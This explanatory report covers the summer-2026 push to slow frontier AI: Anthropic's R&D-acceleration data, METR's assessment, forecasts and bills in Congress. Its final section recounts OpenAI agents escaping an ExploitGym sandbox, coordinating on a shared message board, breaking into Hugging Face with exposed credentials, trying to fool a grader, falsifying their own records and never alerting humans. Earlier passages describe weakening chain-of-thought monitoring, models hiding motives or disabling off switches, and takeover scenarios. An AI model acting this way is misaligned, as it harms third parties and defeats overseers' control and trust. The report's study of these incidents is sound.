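# AI researchers' calls to regulate and slow AI development in summer 2026

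## What happened, and the fear behind it

In the summer of 2026, researchers and executives at the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies publicly warned that people might soon lose control of AI, and asked governments for the means to slow its development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made an early appeal on 4 June in its report *When AI builds itself*. In July, after OpenAI's software agents broke into another company's computers, more than 1,200 employees of competing companies signed a joint statement (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, and an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Members of Congress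 proposed bills ranging from an emergency power to shut systems down to a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes its report on AI that builds AI and says the world should have the option to slow or pause |
| 4 June | A draft bill from Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) would override state AI laws for three years |
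| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) present the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 23 July | Obernolte, Trahan and others introduce the FRONTIER Act, on audits and incident reports |
| 28 July | Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish the statement "Pacing the Frontier" |
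| Late August | OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR publish fuller accounts of the break-in, which involved about 1,200 agents |
| 3 September | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas) announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 6 September | Pachocki publishes his essay |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and the company's head of alignment science publicly agrees with the warning |
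| By 9 September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejects a pause on the ground that China would not join it |
| 16 September | Members of both parties press House leaders to act on AI at once |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |

Press accounts often merge three requests that differ greatly in practice. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build tools for setting the speed of AI development across all companies, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan points out. Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns until companies share common safety standards. Sanders and Casar would halt advanced development by law until a new federal regulator has written rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A separate bill by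 Lieu and Moran would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep a kill switch ready, meaning a technical and legal way for people to shut down an AI system quickly, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) explains.

### The main terms

A company makes an AI model by running a learning procedure over vast amounts of text and other data. Computers repeat one simple optimisation step, each time adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Nobody writes the rules by which the finished model works, and nobody can fully describe its overall working. Pachocki calls it "grown more than designed". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier companies are the ones that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and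 Meta.

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer or the internet. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent asked to fix a faulty program can read the code, change it, run the tests and try again if they fail, without a person approving each step. Some agents hand parts of the task to other agents.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. ("Aims" here means the outcomes that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, and doesn't imply consciousness.) Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles such as honesty when its instructions conflict, the situation is unfamiliar or someone is trying to trick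 it. He thinks value alignment is more important in the long run.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build their successors, so each generation may arrive faster than the last. In June, Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point and might never reach it, but could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### The argument for loss of control

The argument begins with a forecast that AI will overtake people, based mainly on the fact that models have kept improving as companies train them with more computing power. Pachocki says OpenAI became convinced of this pattern around 2017, when several research projects showed consistent gains from scale, and he regards most new algorithms since then as discoveries along the same path. As models have improved, they have become able to finish longer tasks alone. In March 2024, by METR's measure, a Claude model could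 do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Anthropic reports that two years later the figure was twelve hours, with success about half the time.

Pachocki expects progress at this speed to continue into recursive self-improvement. He bases this on internal results he does not describe, so outsiders have to take it partly on trust. He also says an AI can become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it does not match all of them.

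Greater capability would worry people less if developers could confirm what goals a system has. At present they cannot, because training shapes a model's behaviour in the situations developers thought to include, and no satisfactory theory predicts how that behaviour will carry over to the other situations in which the model is used. Researchers call this the problem of generalisation.

Companies still train models for alignment. Usually a second AI grades the model's actions against a written set of principles, and training reinforces the actions that comply. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. Pachocki cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example, in which the agents kept to a limit on manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Developers also try to build on the well-behaved patterns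 of thought that a model has absorbed from its training text. But later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to distort decent-sounding reasoning until it permits whatever reaches the goal.

That leaves checking the result, for which OpenAI relies above all on chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and monitors can read those steps. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what models write there, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide a bad intention. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that the method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which, unlike the reasoning, developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He thinks researchers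 may yet overcome these problems, but he expects AI progress to depend more and more on how far developers can trust monitoring.

A highly capable system that acquired an aim its developers did not intend could resist correction without hating people or having an instinct for survival. Being switched off or retrained would make almost any aim harder to reach, so a system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to prevent both, and to behave well while people are watching. Semafor reports that people have already caught models trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the off switch, and other attempts may have gone unnoticed.

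A system that escaped human control might also get money and people's help. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an essay in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Pachocki expects some agents to win people's cooperation by bargaining, trickery or blackmail. Recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next, could make such behavior harder to detect. In one scenario Anthropic describes, the rare faults of today's models compound with each generation, becoming more common while people understand them less.

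How people would then die is the least definite part of the argument. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* says a rogue system might develop biological or chemical weapons, or cripple infrastructure with a huge cyberattack. A long failure of power and water supplies would kill through hunger and disease. Nobody has shown that any of these would kill everyone. Defenders of the argument answer that you can expect to lose to a far stronger chess player without knowing which move will beat you. Some of them use "doom" to mean the collapse of civilisation or a future that humanity no longer controls, rather than literal extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust. In that case "most people could die", Christiano warns in Axios' *AI's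 extinction debate breaks containment*.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, judged the AI systems of early 2026 incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. But the report came out in February, and *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes later incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all got into other organisations' systems. Even in September, nobody was calling the threat imminent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The insiders who gave warnings that month feared what would follow once AI could improve itself.

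### Deliberate misuse

Public discussion often mixes loss of control with the danger that people will deliberately use AI to do harm. When a terrorist gets a model to help design a virus, the model is doing what its user wants. The two problems need different remedies. Against misuse, companies can screen users and refuse certain requests, and Axios mentions a report by the research organisation RAND with nine strategies against AI-assisted bioweapons. These measures do little about a system that is itself pursuing the wrong aim, and making a model serve its user faithfully does not protect against a user who wants to kill people.

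The line is not perfectly sharp. Pachocki warns that an agent trained and instructed to do damage may go well beyond what its operator wanted. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that other people's AI will pose dangers, and defenders will need these models to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. He accepts that need but denies that it justifies racing ahead at all costs.

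### The step that sceptics reject

Sceptics most often reject the forecast, particularly the claim that AI will soon be improving itself. Scientific American covered such doubts about the June report in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The doubts stem partly from earlier false alarms. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a response to the September warnings, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

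There is also a technical reason to doubt a sudden leap to superintelligence, and Anthropic itself sets out much of it. Research depends on judging which problems are worth the effort, and in June Claude was still far worse at this than people. It is unclear whether present training methods can produce that judgement at all. Chips or electricity may also run short, and progress that looks exponential may be about to slow. If so, AI would remain a very fast assistant. Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight, and that researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It says its models already do this well, so development would accelerate even if people kept choosing the direction.

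The failed prediction of 2023 is good reason to doubt anyone who offers a confident date. It is weaker evidence against the general direction, because the tasks that models can finish have since lengthened from minutes to hours. Much of the argument also holds if progress is slower. If AI overtakes people in twenty years instead of three, developers will still have to learn how to verify its aims, though they will have more time to do so.

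### The statement of 2023 and the law since

Little in the September warnings was new. More senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nam recalls in an opinion article that the leaders of three AI companies signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work underlies modern AI, also signed.

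That sentence warned of a danger without proposing a law, but other appeals were more specific. An open letter of March 2023 asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A later one, which Hinton and Bengio also backed, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted both in a draft bill of March 2026 to stop construction of new AI data centres.

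Very little binding federal law followed. Congress had done little to rein in the AI industry even as the industry's leaders warned of catastrophe, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 23 September 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI oversight and transparency, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that The Independent described as a renewed call on Congress to ban state regulation of AI.

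### How Congress passes a bill

After a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, which can hold hearings, change the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get past this stage. The rest need a vote of the full chamber, called a floor vote, and in the House the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get one. A bill can pass the House with a simple majority, but in the Senate it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before the final vote. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

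Lawmakers sometimes publish a draft, which has no formal standing, to gather reactions before introducing a bill. Obernolte and Trahan's plan to override state laws was still a draft in June, when Roll Call covered it in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a formal bill drawn from that larger draft, followed in July, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

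Most of the summer's work stalled between committee and the House floor. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the floor. The bipartisan appeal of 16 September was addressed to House leaders because only they could readily schedule a vote (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

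The Senate can pass a bill more quickly by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass it without a recorded vote, and it passes immediately unless any senator objects. The procedure suits uncontroversial bills, though senators also use it on contested ones to make an opponent object in public.

A lame-duck session is a meeting of Congress between a November election and the start of the next Congress in January, when members who have lost their seats or are retiring can still vote. Leaders often use the session for business they put off before the election, and may attach smaller bills to a large spending or defence bill that has to pass. Any bill that hasn't passed when a Congress ends expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next one. For the AI bills of summer 2026, that deadline is 3 January 2027.

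## Anthropic's June report on AI that builds AI

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published some of its own data on how much AI models help the people building the next ones. Only the companies hold such data. Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, track how capable models are but cannot show how much they help with this work. Anthropic's data bear on the claim that sceptics doubt most, that AI will soon speed up its own development.

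### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, after four years in which the figure had barely changed.

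Building a model also takes research, which means choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. To test how well Claude can pursue a fixed research goal, Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training runs. The comparisons between models and with the human are more informative.

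In a longer experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

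Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It picked 129 moments from real working sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the proposals of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. This sample favours the models because every human choice in it had room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that models are getting better at such choices, but not that they choose better than researchers do.

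### The option to pause

Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which the company considers unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction, and Anthropic thinks the industry is heading there. In the third, AI reaches full recursive self-improvement. Because the last two would leave societies little time to prepare, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development.

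Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described this as urging an industrywide pause, which is more than Anthropic asked for. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, after agreeing on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic admitted that this is harder than controlling missiles, because a training run is far easier to hide than a silo, and whoever cheats could take the lead. Past arms treaties needed decades to build up inspection and trust. A company could pause alone at once, but Anthropic argued that this would mostly change who is in front. Anthropic promised research and talks on verification, which the July statement and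 a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later addressed.

Critics questioned the company's motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation Nolan put at almost $1 trillion. According to Outlook Business, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, called the proposal a rhetorical play ahead of that sale, about "an option they don't actually plan to take". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of racing ahead and then asking the government to save it from itself. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, was more sympathetic and thought the idea less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently.

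Marcus has a point about how little Anthropic is giving up. Its promise to pause if everyone else verifiably does so doesn't bind it until someone builds a way to verify a pause. But a company that wanted to slow down and feared losing its place would make the same offer, so Anthropic's motive can't be inferred from the offer alone. Knowing the motive also wouldn't settle whether AI development is accelerating.

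### How a feedback loop would work

Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a new model, and each new model lets its researchers work twice as fast. If every model requires the same amount of research, the second will take 6 months, the third 3 months, and the fourth 1.5. Each model takes half the time remaining until month 24, so the total never exceeds 24 months. No real process could continue like this forever, but many generations of progress might fit into a short period before something stopped it.

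But research usually gets harder, because people find the easy improvements first. If each generation needs twice as much research as the last, the doubled speed only offsets the extra work, and every generation still takes 12 months. In general, the time per generation is multiplied by the growth in required research divided by the growth in research speed. The table assumes that each model doubles research speed.

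| Research needed for each generation, compared with the last | Months per generation | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | Never exceeds 24 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 … | Never exceeds 48 months |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Grows by a year each time |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 … | Each generation takes longer |

The effort required for further progress has certainly been growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that before AI helped much, companies sustained a steady rate of progress only by exponentially increasing their staff and computing power. This rules out the top row of the table as a description of the past, but it does not show which of the other rows applies now. A rate estimated from human research may also not hold once AI does much of the work.

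Research speed has to mean the speed of the whole process. If 3 of the original 12 months go on a training run that nobody can shorten, and the speed of everything else doubles with each generation, successive generations take 12, 7.5, 5.25 and 4.1 months, and none can take less than 3. The parts that have not sped up limit the overall pace, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Even so, a new generation every 3 or 4 months would be very fast by present standards.

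### What eight times the code is worth

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and staff may ask it for programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Researchers also spend much of their time on work other than coding.

Kwa (2026) estimated how much research the extra code could represent. Kwa is a researcher at METR, but the estimate is a personal view that some colleagues dispute. It uses a standard economic formula in which output depends on coding and all other work. If coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, and AI helps only with coding, then eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than the formula assumes.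 If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

Kwa's estimate would be lower still if AI makes code longer. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task, though with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this brings the estimate down to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output has more than tripled since then. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone.

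Staff estimates are higher. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. METR (2026) thinks developers in early 2026 probably did work faster with AI, but its follow-up trial provides only weak evidence of how much, partly because of changes in who took part. In a METR survey published in May, respondents reported working three times faster at the median but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence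 about the level of risk.

Making researchers faster doesn't make the whole company proportionally faster, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speedup in research equals the gain in labour raised to the power 0.55, times the gain in computing power raised to the power 0.45. By that formula, if computing power stays the same, researchers who work 2.8 times faster speed up research by less than 1.8 times, and they would have to work about 3.5 times faster to double its speed. This may be why Anthropic could say in April that AI was still well short of doubling its pace of progress, even as its staff reported much larger personal gains.

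But Kwa estimates that computing power is growing threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula would raise research input by about 1.6 times annually even if researchers got no faster. A shortage of computing power can therefore weaken the feedback loop without stopping progress. How much it weakens the loop depends on what happens inside the companies. In June almost all the evidence about that came from Anthropic, whose test of research judgement used a Claude model as the judge.

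### OpenAI's research intern and METR's assessment

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a goal for the company to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had built the intern. Interns usually carry out projects that someone else has chosen, so the claim is consistent with Anthropic's description in June of AI that executes research well while people still set its direction. But there is no agreed test for when an AI system counts as an intern, and OpenAI itself judged that it had met its target.

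METR's work at Anthropic provided a measurement by outsiders, which both companies' statements lacked. The nonprofit published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They examined data on unreleased models, training, headcount and the use of AI within the company. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) explains that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

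METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, devised by the research group Epoch AI, that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

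Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for that lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Because the index covers tasks with clear answers, progress on messier work could be slower.

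METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A technical advance unrelated to automation could also have raised the pace. In April, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability and linked it to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. But METR's baseline period runs to October 2025 and already includes about a year of reasoning models, so their arrival alone cannot easily explain a further doubling.

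The public can't check the case for that 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, says the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were redacted. Mowshowitz says the analysis of possible bottlenecks was too, although METR was able to say that it had found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

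Still, METR is a more reliable source than a company describing itself, and it does not seem to have set out to find this result. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller version, which METR was allowed to read, put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In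 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

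### The November forecasts

If AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up individual researchers by much more. Cotra estimates how much by working backwards from METR's result. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. For better methods alone to double the total pace, researchers would have to find them perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments, and if the two are equally important, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra arrives at about 10 times, meaning each researcher would do ten days' work in a day. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

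This is far above Kwa's 2.5. The calculations concern models some months apart, and Kwa counts only AI's help with coding. Their assumptions also differ, since on Greenblatt's formula a 3.5-fold gain in labour would be enough to double research speed. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. Because it is inferred from METR's doubling, it is not separate evidence for that doubling.

The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", changed its forecasts sharply within days. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had begun to forecast the automation of coding by extrapolating the growth in AI's boost to programmers. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which put the real world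 five months ahead of the group's scenario (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would choose it without any human researchers over the world's best human team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They published in a hurry and accept that their modelling may contain errors, but think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

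Others who reconsidered after METR's report gave different dates. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much stronger, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many people remain sceptical.

These forecasts agree on the direction partly because they draw on the same assessment of one company. To get from METR's finding to a 2027 forecast, a forecaster must also assume that the speed-up will keep growing faster than research gets harder. A year of faster progress is some evidence for that, since the easy ideas should also have been running out sooner, but it does not show that another doubling will follow. The redacted analysis of bottlenecks is directly relevant, and Mowshowitz has backed a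 proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

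## The July break-in by OpenAI's agents

Five weeks after Anthropic published its June report, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the break-in as the first publicly known case of autonomous agents devising and carrying out such an attack.

### The test and the attack

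The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the other agents. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

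Signs of trouble had appeared in May. During a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in a software service shared by many sandboxes, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's accompanying technical report, on 27 June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. By 8 July, agents had set up a new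 message board.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them for the others. Agents got into the company's servers on 11 July and spread through its network over the next two days. They ran commands on 41 servers and took four private code repositories and some internal data. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once, and investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

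Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned to the company's own network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July. This set off an alert, and on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, OpenAI staff found that they were holding credentials stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement only because they had attacked its network too. It made its part public on 21 July.

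Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also asked the company to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins calls OpenAI's disclosure a publicity announcement first and an admission of fault second. Lieu and Moran presented their kill switch bill two days after the disclosure, and California sued OpenAI over the incident in November.

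### METR's investigation

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which are both AI safety organisations. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. METR worked unpaid, as it usually does, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

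The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test, though OpenAI had first said that they were after the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents then looked for a way to fool that grader, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

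Many of the agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The test had 198 such tasks out of 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. The agents divided up the work of cheating. Some assigned jobs to others, and some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the rest.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. A few refused to take part. One agent vetoed another's plan to email a researcher for access to data, saying it would manipulate a real person. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only a handful that considered it.

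In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions. These were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated grader, with little sign of trying to deceive people. OpenAI says in its technical report that the tampering it observed never affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with false entries in the transcripts it gave METR, unless the logs are separate from those transcripts.

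OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's network, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. The investigators noticed that its analysis tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it covered, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. The number of participants rests on fairly solid records, but the account of their motives deserves less confidence because it depends more on the model's summaries.

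### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI began halting the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. By 23 July it had stopped its work with the research model's whole family, except for one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. It ended all training and use of the research model itself on 25 July. OpenAI (2026) says it has encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

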